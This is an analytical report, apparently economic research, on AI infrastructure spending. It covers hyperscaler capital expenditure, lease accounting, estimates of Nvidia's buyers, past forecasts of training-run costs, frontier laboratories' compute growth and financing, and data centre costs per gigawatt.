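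AWS's share of Amazon's capital spending changes too much from quarter to quarter to apply a fixed percentage. In the third quarter of 2026 AWS spent $51.1 billion, or 65% of Amazon's total. (Fitzgerald gives over 73%, which doesn't match his own dollar figures.) At 65%, AWS would get $143 billion of the $220 billion planned for 2026, and at the 2025 share of 72% it would get $158 billion. Amazon has said only that AWS will get the majority.

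Cloud companies also buy many servers for websites, databases and other non-AI work. Microsoft separates its spending into long-lived assets, such as buildings, and short-lived ones, mainly GPUs and ordinary processors (CPUs). It doesn't say how much of the short-lived spending is for AI.

| Microsoft's spending | Total | Short-lived share | Short-lived assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to September 2025 | $34.9 billion | about half | $17 billion |
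| October to December 2025 | $37.5 billion | about two thirds | $25 billion |
| April to June 2026 | $41 billion | about two thirds | $27 billion |
| July to September 2026 | $45.2 billion | about three quarters | $34 billion |

Directions on Microsoft (2025), an independent research firm, reports that spending on short-lived assets in the first of these quarters included replacements for worn-out servers and network equipment. Microsoft (2026) said the same about the next quarter. A replacement server counts as capital expenditure even if it adds no capacity.

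Spending on short-lived assets roughly doubled in a year while the total rose 30%. That suggests a shift from buildings to chips, but part of the apparent shift comes from an accounting change in July 2026 that removed many building leases from the total.

AI computing is also becoming harder to separate from ordinary computing. An AI agent that searches a database and runs programs needs CPUs as well as AI chips. Microsoft said customers increasingly combine the two, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said customers who spend more on AI also use more of the company's ordinary cloud services. Estimators could reasonably count those CPUs as AI compute or leave them out, but the companies publish too little for them to do either precisely.

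Google said that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the third quarter of 2026 went to servers and networks and 35% to data centres. This budget also covers Search, YouTube and the cloud business, and the split is little help in estimating how much of it is for AI. Servers and networks account for a similar share of the cost, 68%, in Epoch AI's model of an AI data centre, but the share could be similar in an ordinary data centre too.

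Capital expenditure can also leave out AI hardware, because goods that a company buys to resell count as inventory instead. Google said that paying for the TPU systems it sells to other companies had reduced its cash flow. Those systems therefore don't belong in its $51.4 billion of capital expenditure, although TPUs it rents out do.

### Leases

Companies can lease a data centre instead of buying it. Long leases that accountants treat like purchases are called finance leases, and the rest are operating leases. Hyperscalers differ in how they count these leases in the capital expenditure they announce.

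Microsoft's capital spending figure includes the full value of new finance leases, plus equipment it has received but not yet paid for. For finance leases, Meta (2026) includes only the repayments it made during the year. Google and Oracle report cash spending. To make the companies comparable, Epoch AI adds cash spending and new finance leases from their regulatory filings instead of using their announced totals. It says its total understates their investment because it leaves out operating leases.

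Microsoft, for example, announced $37.5 billion of capital spending for the last quarter of 2025. Of this, $29.9 billion was cash paid for property and equipment, and $6.7 billion was finance leases. The remaining $0.9 billion was presumably equipment it hadn't yet paid for. Over the whole year, finance leases came to $29 billion, a quarter of Microsoft's total.

A change of accounting assumption can move billions of dollars out of capital expenditure. In April 2026 Microsoft planned to spend $190 billion that year, according to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). In July it raised the assumed life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. A lease normally counts as a finance lease if it covers most of the asset's life, which companies often take to mean at least 75%. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so many future leases would become operating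 leases and drop out of the capital expenditure total. Microsoft lowered its forecast to $175 billion and said its investment plans were otherwise unchanged. It later cut the forecast to $170 billion because other companies delivered capacity late.

Oracle leases most of its buildings and starts paying for a data centre only when the landlord hands it over. It spent about $35 billion in the four quarters to November 2025, and it told investors that the "vast majority" was for equipment. If the whole $35 billion went to servers and networks for AI, the proportions in Epoch AI's data centre model imply that others spent about $16 billion on the buildings and utilities. At the Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, where Oracle supplies compute to OpenAI, the site belongs wholly or partly to the developer Crusoe and the investment firm Blue Owl.

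Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana belongs to a separate company in which Meta has a 20% share. Meta's payments to use the site will count as operating costs. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of Hyperion and a similar project in Texas at $41 billion, so outside investors are due to provide about $33 billion. He doesn't know whether Meta's 20% will appear in its capital expenditure.

An estimator can count the missing buildings by adding the landlords' spending, but only for those on operating leases. Microsoft's total already includes the value of buildings on finance leases, so adding the landlords' construction costs for those would count them twice.

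### Comparing the budgets with Nvidia's sales

None of the five companies says how much of its capital expenditure goes to AI chips. Epoch AI starts from analysts' estimates of who bought Nvidia's hardware, then checks whether the implied purchases fit the buyers' budgets:

Nvidia's share of a budget = buyer's share of Nvidia's data centre revenue × that revenue ÷ buyer's capital expenditure

The check works best for Microsoft and Meta, which rely mainly on Nvidia. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that through January 2025 Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue and Meta for 9.3%. After Epoch AI rescales it, the research firm Omdia's count of 2024 purchases (485,000 AI chips for Microsoft and 224,000 for Meta) gives similar shares. About 88% of Nvidia's revenue came from data centres, and hyperscalers have little use for its gaming chips, so Epoch AI divides Bloomberg's shares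 by 0.88 to get roughly 21% of data centre revenue for Microsoft and 11% for Meta.

Epoch AI finds that the implied purchases rose quickly as a share of both companies' budgets in 2023 and reached about 30% in 2024. A rough calculation from annual totals, using Nvidia data centre revenue of $115 billion in 2024 and about $195 billion in 2025, gives similar results.

| | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue | Implied purchases | Capital expenditure | Nvidia's share of the budget |
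|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 2024 | 21% | $24 billion | $76 billion | 32% |
| Meta, 2024 | 11% | $13 billion | $39 billion | 32% |
| Microsoft, 2025 | 21% | $41 billion | $118 billion | 35% |
| Meta, 2025, if its share stayed the same | 11% | $21 billion | $72 billion | 30% |
| Meta, 2025, Epoch AI's revised share | 13% | $25 billion | $72 billion | 35% |

If Meta's share of Nvidia's sales had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have taken a smaller part of Meta's budget in 2025, even though AI was driving the budget up. Epoch AI thought this was probably wrong and raised Meta's share to about 13%. The adjustment is sensible, but the 35% in the last row is no longer independent evidence, because Epoch AI used Meta's budget to choose the 13%.

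The check can rule out only large errors. If it is plausible that Microsoft spent anywhere from 25% to 45% of its 2025 budget on Nvidia products, its share of Nvidia's sales could be anywhere from 15% to 27%. Epoch AI also made a rough estimate of Nvidia purchases directly from the budgets, which put Microsoft at 18% of Nvidia's 2025 sales and Meta at 11%. These shares were lower than the ones Epoch AI had adopted, but close enough that it kept its figures.

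Nvidia often records a sale before the hyperscaler receives the finished machines, so when sales are growing, dividing one year's sales by the same year's capital expenditure slightly overstates Nvidia's share of that spending.

Nvidia's share of a company's capital expenditure is smaller than AI's share, because AI chips also need servers and buildings. Suppose 82% of Microsoft's $41 billion, or about $34 billion, went to chips and the rest to networking, the same split as in one of Nvidia's 2025 quarters. If chips make up half the cost of an AI data centre, the full cost was about $67 billion, or 57% of Microsoft's capital expenditure. The same calculation for Meta, using the 13% share, also gives roughly 57%. If chips make up 60% of the cost, the AI share falls to 47%, and if they make up 40%, it rises to 71%. Including chips from AMD and those the companies design themselves would raise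 the AI share slightly.

Applying 57% to the four companies' 2025 spending, excluding the $38 billion Amazon spent outside AWS, gives about $215 billion for AI. This estimate is rough because Google and AWS buy many cheaper chips of their own and may divide their budgets differently.

### Nvidia's largest customers

There is less evidence for Google, Amazon and Oracle. Google's and Amazon's budgets are hard to compare with their Nvidia purchases because both companies have large programmes for their own chips. Epoch AI relies on the analysts' estimates for them, adjusted to fit Nvidia's statements about its customers.

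| Buyer | Share of Nvidia's data centre revenue, 2024 | Share, 2025 | Implied purchases, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% | $41 billion |
| Meta | 11% | 13% | $25 billion |
| Amazon | 8% | 9% | $18 billion |
| Google | 8% | 9% | $18 billion |
| Oracle | about 5% | 7–8% | $15 billion |
| Everyone else | 47% | about 40% | $79 billion |

These purchases include networking equipment. Oracle's $15 billion is about 42% of its capital expenditure, a higher share than at Microsoft or Meta, as expected given that Oracle leases its buildings. The Oracle estimate also fits the evidence from Abilene. It implies that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100e of Nvidia chips in the first three quarters of 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that about half that amount was in place at Abilene by September.

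Press reports can be a poor guide to individual orders. The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend $40 billion on 400,000 Nvidia chips for Abilene. Racks with that many chips would have cost about $20 billion, so the reported sum may have included a larger expansion or other equipment.

Nvidia's statements about its customers are easy to misread because the group of companies they cover changes. Through most of 2025, Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about half of its data centre revenue. Epoch AI takes this term to mean Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. For the quarter ending in January 2026, Nvidia said that "hyperscalers" made up slightly over half, but this time it included Meta. Nvidia said the five companies' combined share had fallen, even though the two figures are almost the same.

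A share of revenue also differs slightly from a share of chips. SemiAnalysis reports that hyperscalers pay 5% to 10% less for Nvidia servers than smaller cloud companies do. If hyperscalers make up a share h of the market and get a discount d, the number of chips they receive per dollar, relative to the market average, is

(1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

With h at 50%, this is 1.03 for a 5% discount and 1.06 for a 10% discount. Epoch AI raises their chip counts accordingly.

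The hyperscalers' share of the world's compute is larger than their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71% of the AI compute it tracks at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. They own about 60% of the compute that comes from Nvidia chips.

### The buyers outside the five

Buyers outside the five hyperscalers accounted for about 40% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025. If chips also made up half the cost of these buyers' data centres, the $79 billion they spent with Nvidia corresponds to about $130 billion of data centre spending. That spending appears in the hyperscalers' capital expenditure only where a hyperscaler has a finance lease on the same equipment.

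Many of these buyers are neoclouds, smaller companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. CoreWeave is the largest, with about 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimated this from the company's disclosures of chip numbers and power capacity. It then used rental prices to calculate that the fleet should have earned $4.9 billion in revenue that year, close to the $5.1 billion CoreWeave reported. CoreWeave planned to spend $30 billion to $35 billion in 2026, about as much as Oracle spent in the four quarters to November 2025.

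Governments outside the United States also promote large projects, which Nvidia calls "sovereign AI". These projects made up 15% of Nvidia's data centre revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion. Private companies, including neoclouds, own many of them, so adding government and neocloud totals together would count some sites twice. Hyperscaler totals also leave out Tesla, which said it had the equivalent of 120,000 H100s for training in September 2025, and Chinese technology companies, which also buy nearly all of Huawei's chips.

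SpaceX has become one of the largest spenders since it merged with xAI. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, 2026) puts the combined capital expenditure of SpaceX and the five hyperscalers at an annual rate of $1 trillion in the third quarter of 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent at a rate of about $840 billion, which leaves roughly $160 billion for Oracle and SpaceX. Some of SpaceX's share would have gone to rockets and satellites.

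Klein also expects Anthropic and OpenAI to become significant direct buyers of data centre equipment, in which case a total for the same five hyperscalers will miss a growing part of the spending.

### The national accounts

Government statisticians measure investment by every business in the country, so they don't have to choose which companies to count. In the third quarter of 2026, US businesses spent the equivalent of 2.5% of GDP on computers, telecoms equipment and data centre construction. Klein compares this with a stable average of 1.3% from 2009 to 2024.

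US GDP is roughly $32 trillion a year, so 2.5% of it is about $800 billion. The rise above the old average is 1.2% of GDP, or about $380 billion a year. Much of that rise is probably due to AI, but the statistics don't separate AI servers from office computers. They also exclude some AI spending, because the power equipment a data centre needs is counted in other categories.

The $800 billion covers every business in the United States, but it is less than the $1 trillion rate for Klein's six companies. The companies' figure includes warehouses, vehicles and land. Buying land doesn't count as investment in the national accounts because the land already existed. The companies' figure also includes data centres abroad, and Microsoft alone opened data centres on five continents between April and June 2026.

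Imports complicate the comparison with GDP, which measures what a country produces. Statisticians add up spending by households, businesses and government, add exports, and subtract imports:

GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company imports $100 million of servers and pays US builders $40 million for a data centre to house them. Investment rises by $140 million and imports by $100 million, so GDP rises by only $40 million. The 2.5% still includes the full $140 million, because it measures all such spending, including spending on imports, as a share of US GDP. Data centres and computers therefore don't make up 2.5% of what the country produces.

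The effect is large because much of the hardware comes from Asia. Klein reports that imports are still surging, and the six suppliers he names as the main beneficiaries include Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and TSMC of Taiwan.

An estimate of spending on compute should include imports, because the buyer paid for them wherever they were made, but a claim about economic growth has to exclude them. Axios' *The AI investment surge is getting even bigger* (2026) credits AI investment with powering US growth in 2025. The companies' budgets alone aren't enough to support that claim, since part of the money paid for production in other countries.

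The national accounts avoid one kind of double counting by treating the rent an AI lab pays for cloud compute as a running cost. Servers that Microsoft buys and rents to OpenAI therefore count as investment only once.

### The same year, from $359 billion to $500 billion

Market-research firms publish totals for "hyperscale" spending but disagree on which companies to count. Platformonomics notes that Morgan Stanley counts 11 hyperscalers and Synergy Research 21. A market report sold by GII Research puts hyperscale capital expenditure at $500 billion in 2025. The companies it covers include the neoclouds CoreWeave and Nebius, the Chinese retailer JD, and Fujitsu and SAP, which have moved away from owning infrastructure.

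| What the total includes | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, as counted by Bloomberg | $359 billion |
| The same four, with only AWS for Amazon | $378 billion |
| The same four, all spending, including finance leases | $416 billion |
| The same four plus Oracle | about $451 billion |
| The market report's wider list | $500 billion |

Bloomberg's figure, which Axios cites, is $57 billion below Fitzgerald's for the same four companies. Leaving out Microsoft's finance leases would explain about half of the gap. The rest may be because Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so a "2025" figure can include the second half of 2024, when Microsoft was spending less.

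Definitions also differ for 2026. EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026) cites a July estimate by the data company FactSet of nearly $800 billion, including finance leases and customer prepayments. The four companies' own plans at the time came to $720 billion to $745 billion. Comparing FactSet's figure for 2026 with Bloomberg's for 2025 would suggest that spending was more than doubling, but the companies' plans imply growth of about 75%.

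## Forecasts of spending growth since 2018, and what happened

The largest buyers have raised their capital expenditure by about 70% a year since 2023. That growth has been steady, but it covers only a short period, and people were extrapolating AI spending before 2023. Most of their forecasts were of the cost of the most expensive single training run rather than the industry's total spending, and the two have grown very differently.

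### Tenfold a year

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems released since 2012. Compute for the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown roughly tenfold a year. OpenAI thought the hardware for these runs cost less than $10 million to buy. The world spent about $1 trillion a year on hardware of all kinds, so absolute limits seemed far away. In the paper, OpenAI gave no end date and said only that it would be a mistake to be confident the trend would stop soon. Greg Brockman, then its chief technology officer, told a congressional committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years.

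Two months later, Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, worked out what that would cost. The calculation depends on an identity that links compute to dollars:

growth in compute bought = growth in spending × growth in price-performance

If spending rises 70% and chips deliver 30% more per dollar, buyers get 1.7 × 1.3, or about 2.2 times as much compute. Carey ran the calculation in the other direction. Compute was growing tenfold a year, but price-performance took 4 to 12 years to grow tenfold, so nearly all the growth had to come from spending. He found that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in his algebra makes this a little too slow. The correct figures are 1.05 to 1.28 years.)

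Carey estimated that AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system, cost about $10 million, including earlier experiments. Starting from that figure, the cost of the largest training run would reach $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, within five to six years. A private company able to spend at most $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, could no longer afford the largest run after 3.5 to 4.5 years. Brockman's five-year forecast therefore looked implausible without government money.

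Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, added that faster growth in compute was not obviously good news for AI progress. If developers had used more compute than people realised, each unit had produced less progress than people thought. He also noted that OpenAI's data covered only the best-funded projects, which makes it a poor guide to the industry's total.

### The trend breaks

According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (alexlyzhov, 2021), the trend had already stalled when OpenAI published it. Compute for the largest run less than doubled between 2018 and 2021, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. To stay on the trend line, a run in April 2021 would have needed about 100 times the compute of GPT-3 and cost $200 million to $1.5 billion.

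Even this was disputed, because readers disagreed about how much compute was used to train AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft. alexlyzhov estimated 2 × 10^23 FLOP. One commenter pointed to an earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24, which would have meant the trend roughly continued, and another later corrected the figure to 6 × 10^22. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 40.

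Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, calculated when the trend would become unaffordable. They measured compute in petaFLOPS-days (about 8.6 × 10^19 FLOP each) and priced a petaFLOPS-day at about $450, based on Google's advertised TPU rates. On that trend, a training run by the end of 2021 would need just over a million petaFLOPS-days and cost more than $450 million. The cost would soon exceed that of famous scientific projects.

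| Comparison | Cost | When the largest run would match it |
|---|---|---|
| National Ignition Facility, a US fusion laboratory | $3.5 billion | October 2022 |
| Search for the Higgs boson | $13.25 billion | May 2023 |
| One year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's GDP | $450 billion | October 2024 |
| US GDP | over $20 trillion | June 2026 |

With growth this fast, large errors in the inputs hardly change the dates. If compute per dollar doubled every two years, the run's cost would pass US GDP in May 2027 instead of June 2026. The Apollo figure is about four times too high. Lohn and Musser put the programme at 2.2% of GDP a year, but Carey notes that NASA's whole budget peaked in 1966 at $4.5 billion, which was 0.55% of that year's GDP of $815 billion. Correcting this moves the date by only two doublings, or seven months.

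Chip supply implied an even earlier limit. Lohn and Musser made a generous estimate that 35 million AI chips a year went into data centres. By December 2025, a single training run on the trend line would have needed all of those chips for three years. They concluded that the trend would break within two or three years and might already have done so.

They were right. Extending their trend line to July 2025 gives a training run of about 5 × 10^29 FLOP, which would cost roughly $670 billion at the earlier rental price of $139 million per 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4, the largest known run of that month, used about a thousandth as much compute.

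Growth then picked up again, and the largest training run grew about fourfold a year between GPT-3 in 2020 and Grok 4 in 2025. The growth rate has therefore varied widely. It was tenfold a year until 2018, less than 26% a year for the next three years, and then about fourfold a year, with no publicly known increase in the largest run since July 2025.

### Forecasts in dollars

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, forecast when developers could afford to train an AI that would transform the economy. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's assumptions about spending. The cost of the most expensive training run would be $1 billion in 2025, double every two years to reach $100 billion in 2040, and eventually level off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP.

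Cotra based the 2040 figure on how much a company could raise. The largest technology companies held $50 billion to $100 billion in cash and had market values near $1 trillion. She thought one might borrow 10% to 50% of its market value for a project this promising. She also assumed the whole project would cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final training run, which left about $100 billion for the run.

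Cotra's early numbers were too high. She thought a $20 million training run was quite likely by the end of 2020 and an $80 million run by the end of 2021. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million, and GPT-4, which cost $60 million to $80 million in rented compute, didn't finish training until August 2022. That month, Cotra wrote that a billion-dollar run by 2025 seemed a little less likely because technology shares had fallen. Her original forecast for 2025 was fairly close, since the compute for Grok 4 would have cost about $700 million to rent.

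Forecasts from a tournament held between June and October 2022 were much less accurate. Its "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, gave a median forecast of $35 million for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024. GPT-4 had probably passed that before the tournament closed, though nobody outside OpenAI could have known. Some of the forecasters had argued that training costs had been stuck at about $10 million for years. The superforecasters' forecasts for 2024 and 2050 imply that the cost of the largest run would double every 8.4 years and reach only about $300 million in 2050, a level developers passed by 2025.

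Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Ben Cottier, used data on 124 systems from 2009 to 2022. Training cost grew about 3.1-fold a year (0.49 orders of magnitude) across these systems. For the 25 systems with unusually large training runs since 2015, it grew only 1.6-fold a year (0.2 orders of magnitude). The two rates can't both last, because ordinary systems would soon cost more to train than the largest ones.

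Cottier's simple extrapolation started from Google's Minerva, which at $3.3 million was the most expensive system in the data, and used the faster rate. On that basis, a training run would cost 1% of US GDP ($233 billion) in 2032. For his best guess, he allowed for missing data and slower future growth by starting at $380 million in 2025 and using the slower rate, which moved the date to 2040.

| Forecast for the largest run | Target date | Forecast cost | Largest known run by then |
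|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2025 | $1 billion | about $700 million |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | end of 2024 | $35 million | about $390 million |
| Cottier's simple extrapolation, 2023 | start of 2025 | $55 million | about $390 million |
| Cottier's best guess, 2023 | start of 2025 | $380 million | about $390 million |
| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | start of 2027 | $1 billion | about $400 million so far |

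The $390 million is the estimate for GPT-4.5, and the other two outcomes are for Grok 4. The last row uses amortised cost, so its figure for Grok 4 is lower. Cottier's best guess was almost exactly right, but this was partly luck. GPT-4.5 could have cost anywhere from $130 million to $1.2 billion, and his forecast covered only the cost of the chips, spread over two years, not the cost of renting compute. His judgement still made the forecast much better than the simple extrapolation, which was too low by a factor of seven, mostly because it started from a model that cost far less to train than the most expensive one.

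### One run and the whole industry

The forecasts for single training runs would have done little to predict the industry's spending. OpenAI expected to spend $416 million on computing and data in 2022, and its cloud bill in 2025 was about 40 times that. Over roughly the same period, the cost of its largest known training run rose only five- or sixfold, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5. Most of the new money went into experiments and inference.

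Carey, Cotra and Cottier all used 1% of US GDP as the limit for one training run. Grok 4 cost $700 million, or about 0.002% of GDP, so that limit did not cause the slowdown. But Epoch AI expected the industry's total capital expenditure on AI to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3% of US GDP. In 2018, OpenAI had used the same amount as the entire world's hardware budget to show how distant the limits were.

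The growth rate of the industry's spending has fallen since 2023. Nvidia's data centre revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2023, 2.4-fold in 2024 and about 1.7-fold in 2025. Extrapolating the 2024 rate would have overestimated 2025 revenue by more than 40%.

Price-performance is also hard to predict, so the identity doesn't remove this problem. Epoch AI uses the historical improvement rate of about 30% a year. With 70% more spending, that gives 2.2-fold growth in the compute added each year, but additions grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Spending on chips rose 60% to 80% that year, so price-performance must have improved by 50% to 70%. The identity also applies only to compute bought during a year, not to the total stock.

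### When two laboratories run out of room

OpenAI and Anthropic have so far been able to grow faster than the industry because most of the world's AI compute belonged to someone else's projects. In May 2026 Epoch AI argued that this room could run out within a few years. Suppose the two have 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples. Then

share after t years = 20% × (4 ÷ 3)^t

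| Years | Share of the two laboratories | Growth in everyone else's compute that year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | |
| 1 | 27% | 2.8-fold |
| 2 | 36% | 2.6-fold |
| 3 | 47% | 2.4-fold |
| 4 | 63% | 2.1-fold |
| 5 | 84% | 1.3-fold |

Epoch AI rounds the last share to about 80%. Seven months later, the two would need all the compute in the world, and chip production would then limit how fast they could grow.

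The limit would probably come sooner in practice. The last column shows that by the fifth year, Google, Meta, every Chinese developer and everyone else could add only 28% to their combined compute. Google and Meta own about a third of the world's total and need much of it themselves. Long-term contracts commit much of the rest to other users, although a laboratory can sometimes buy out another user, as Anthropic did at Colossus 1. If the two laboratories could never get more than 60% of the total, they would reach their limit in less than four years.

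Epoch AI calls the example naive, and its result is very sensitive to the gap between the growth rates of the world's compute and the laboratories' compute. If the world's compute grows 2.5-fold a year instead of threefold, the two laboratories would need all of it after 3.4 years. If the world's compute triples each year but the laboratories' grows only 3.5-fold, they would not need all of it for more than ten years.

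Spending in 2026 fits the argument so far. If OpenAI spends the $50 billion it planned and Anthropic spends as much in the fourth quarter as in the third, their combined spending on compute will have grown about 3.4-fold in a year. The four largest hyperscalers plan to raise capital expenditure by about 75%. The amount of compute grew less than the two labs' spending because Anthropic paid extra for short-term capacity. OpenAI's growth may also be slowing. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI expects "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year from 2025, compared with threefold a year before.

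Once the laboratories can no longer increase their share of the industry's compute, they can keep quadrupling their own compute each year only if the whole industry does the same. With price-performance improving by 30% to 45% a year, spending would have to grow roughly threefold a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $20 trillion in 2030, compared with a US GDP of about $32 trillion today. Epoch AI thinks such growth would be possible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy. Even at 70% growth a year, spending would pass today's US GDP in 2034.

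The stock of AI compute would keep growing even if spending slowed. If the stock tripled in a year and spending then stayed flat while price-performance improved by 30% a year, the stock would still grow by 87% the next year and 60% the year after. If spending later grew only as fast as the economy, at about 3% a year, annual purchases of compute would double roughly every 28 months. That is slower growth than Epoch AI found for training compute before the deep learning boom, when it doubled about every 20 months.

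### GDP, profits and chip supply

Comparing spending with GDP is useful, but no particular percentage is a hard limit. Fortune (2024) quotes Lennart Heim, a researcher on AI and compute, saying that "the capabilities need to be quite good" to justify spending 1% of GDP on one training run. Heim had warned in 2023 that the hardware for a single model could in theory cost more than US GDP by about the mid-2030s. Lohn and Musser had projected a similar level of cost for 2026. Much of the difference probably comes from the assumed growth rate, since by 2022 Epoch AI was estimating that training compute doubled every six months rather than every 3.4 months.

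Profits are a more immediate limit. According to Epoch AI, capital expenditure now takes up most of the operating profits of the hyperscalers that lead the build-out. If spending keeps growing by 70% a year and profits grow more slowly, these companies will have to borrow or raise money from investors to cover a growing share of that spending.

Higher spending also may not buy more chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on new capacity in 2026, while its customers asked for even more capacity. If supply falls behind demand, extra spending raises prices, so price-performance improves more slowly or even gets worse. An estimator who assumes the usual 30% improvement will then overestimate how much compute the spending buys.

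### Borrowing against future revenue

Anthropic's recent borrowing is the best evidence that money is not yet the main constraint. In November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion, it announced a $50 billion investment in infrastructure. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the project, much of which was arranged before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026.

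The larger part, $34.5 billion, pays for more than a gigawatt of TPU systems. A company set up for the purpose borrows the money, buys the machines and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Anthropic's lease payments repay the lenders, who can claim the machines if the payments stop.

| Debt | Amount | Interest rate | Support from Broadcom |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, senior | $6 billion | US Treasury yield plus 1 percentage point | yes |
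| A2, senior | $24 billion | 5.75% | yes |
| B, junior | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | no |

If Anthropic defaults, Broadcom covers the senior lenders' remaining losses up to a reported $29 billion. The junior lenders get paid last and have no such protection, so they charge 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. Another $15.2 billion pays for five data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of IT power. Anthropic leases them through a company called Fluidstack, and Google covers part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying rent.

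Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute. That seems right for 2026, but the evidence is weaker for a much larger scale. Only 13% of the debt for the chips came from lenders who accepted Anthropic's credit without Broadcom's support. Broadcom and its partners want to finance more than 20 gigawatts this way by 2028, which would cost around $700 billion at the same price. If Broadcom supported the same proportion, its guarantees would come to about $600 billion, or seven years of AI chip revenue at the rate it forecast for late 2026. They wouldn't all be outstanding at once, because the risk falls as Anthropic pays. But later deals will probably need many more lenders willing to accept Anthropic's credit without a guarantee.

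Investors can also fund the laboratories by buying shares. Semafor reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in one round, which would pay for 20 months of compute at its spending rate in the third quarter of 2026. If that spending kept quadrupling every year, the money would last about 10 months.

Smaller cloud companies may already be short of capital. The Information describes capital, rather than compute, as the main bottleneck, and puts the investment needed by 2030 at close to $7 trillion. It cites Nvidia's chief executive as estimating that a gigawatt can cost as much as $50 billion, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion. The article introduces a panel of executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda, which all need outside money to grow. Anthropic's success doesn't rule out such a shortage, because these smaller companies can't all count on Google or Broadcom to guarantee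 their debts.

Jim Prusko of Magnetar, a major backer of CoreWeave, told a conference that a political backlash against data centres could stop companies from installing the compute they need, The Information reports. Another speaker said that a slight flattening in the acceleration would be enough to make investors nervous, even if growth didn't fall.

A sharp fall in AI companies' share prices would make it more expensive for them to raise money by selling shares, though it wouldn't cancel orders they had already placed. A deep slump could also hurt Anthropic, Broadcom and Google at the same time, leaving lenders to rely on the guarantees just when the guarantors were weaker. The interest rates on Anthropic's existing debt are poor evidence of what lenders would charge in those conditions.

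## The year 2025: comparing the totals

Buyers spent about $190 billion on AI chips in 2025. The five hyperscalers' capital expenditure was about $451 billion, and OpenAI and Anthropic paid about $23 billion for cloud compute. These figures partly cover the same machines, so an estimator has to put them on a common definition before checking whether they agree.

### From chips to data centres

Published estimates of the cost of an AI data centre range from $25 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt. Much of the spread comes from differences in which power the estimates count.

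| Estimate | Cost per gigawatt | What the gigawatt measures |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, November 2025 | $44 billion | servers only |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $38 billion | all IT equipment |
| Bernstein, November 2025 | $35 billion | probably IT equipment and some cooling |
| S&P Global, September 2025 prices | $25–30 billion | unclear |
| Nvidia, 2025 | $50–60 billion | unclear |

The $44 billion comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). Dividing it by 1.14 to allow for IT equipment outside the servers gives about $39 billion, nearly the same as the 2026 figure. S&P Global's (2026) figure may be lower because it measures total facility power for its inference data centre. Bernstein's estimate appears in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), along with its view that Nvidia's figure is high because Nvidia was thinking of future, more expensive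 chips.

The share of data center spending that goes to chips matters more for this comparison than the total cost per gigawatt. A gigawatt of IT power runs about 478,000 GB200s. At $37,000 each, they cost $17.7 billion, or 47% of Epoch AI's $38 billion total. Bernstein puts the chip share at 39%, with 13% for networking and close to a third for mechanical and electrical systems. Dividing the $190 billion spent on chips by these two chip shares gives total spending of $404 billion and $487 billion, respectively.

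The ratio of a data centre's total cost to the cost of its chips varies with the type of chip. In a data centre filled with Nvidia's chips, the chips account for $39 of every $100 spent, so the whole data centre costs 2.6 times as much as its chips. Bernstein estimates that using racks built around custom chips, such as Google's, cuts the total by only 19%, to $81. If the entire saving comes from cheaper chips, they account for $20 of that $81, and the data centre costs about four times as much as its chips.

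Power gets around this problem, because a building's cost depends on how much electricity the chips draw, whatever their price:

full cost = price of chips + gigawatts of IT power × cost per gigawatt of everything else

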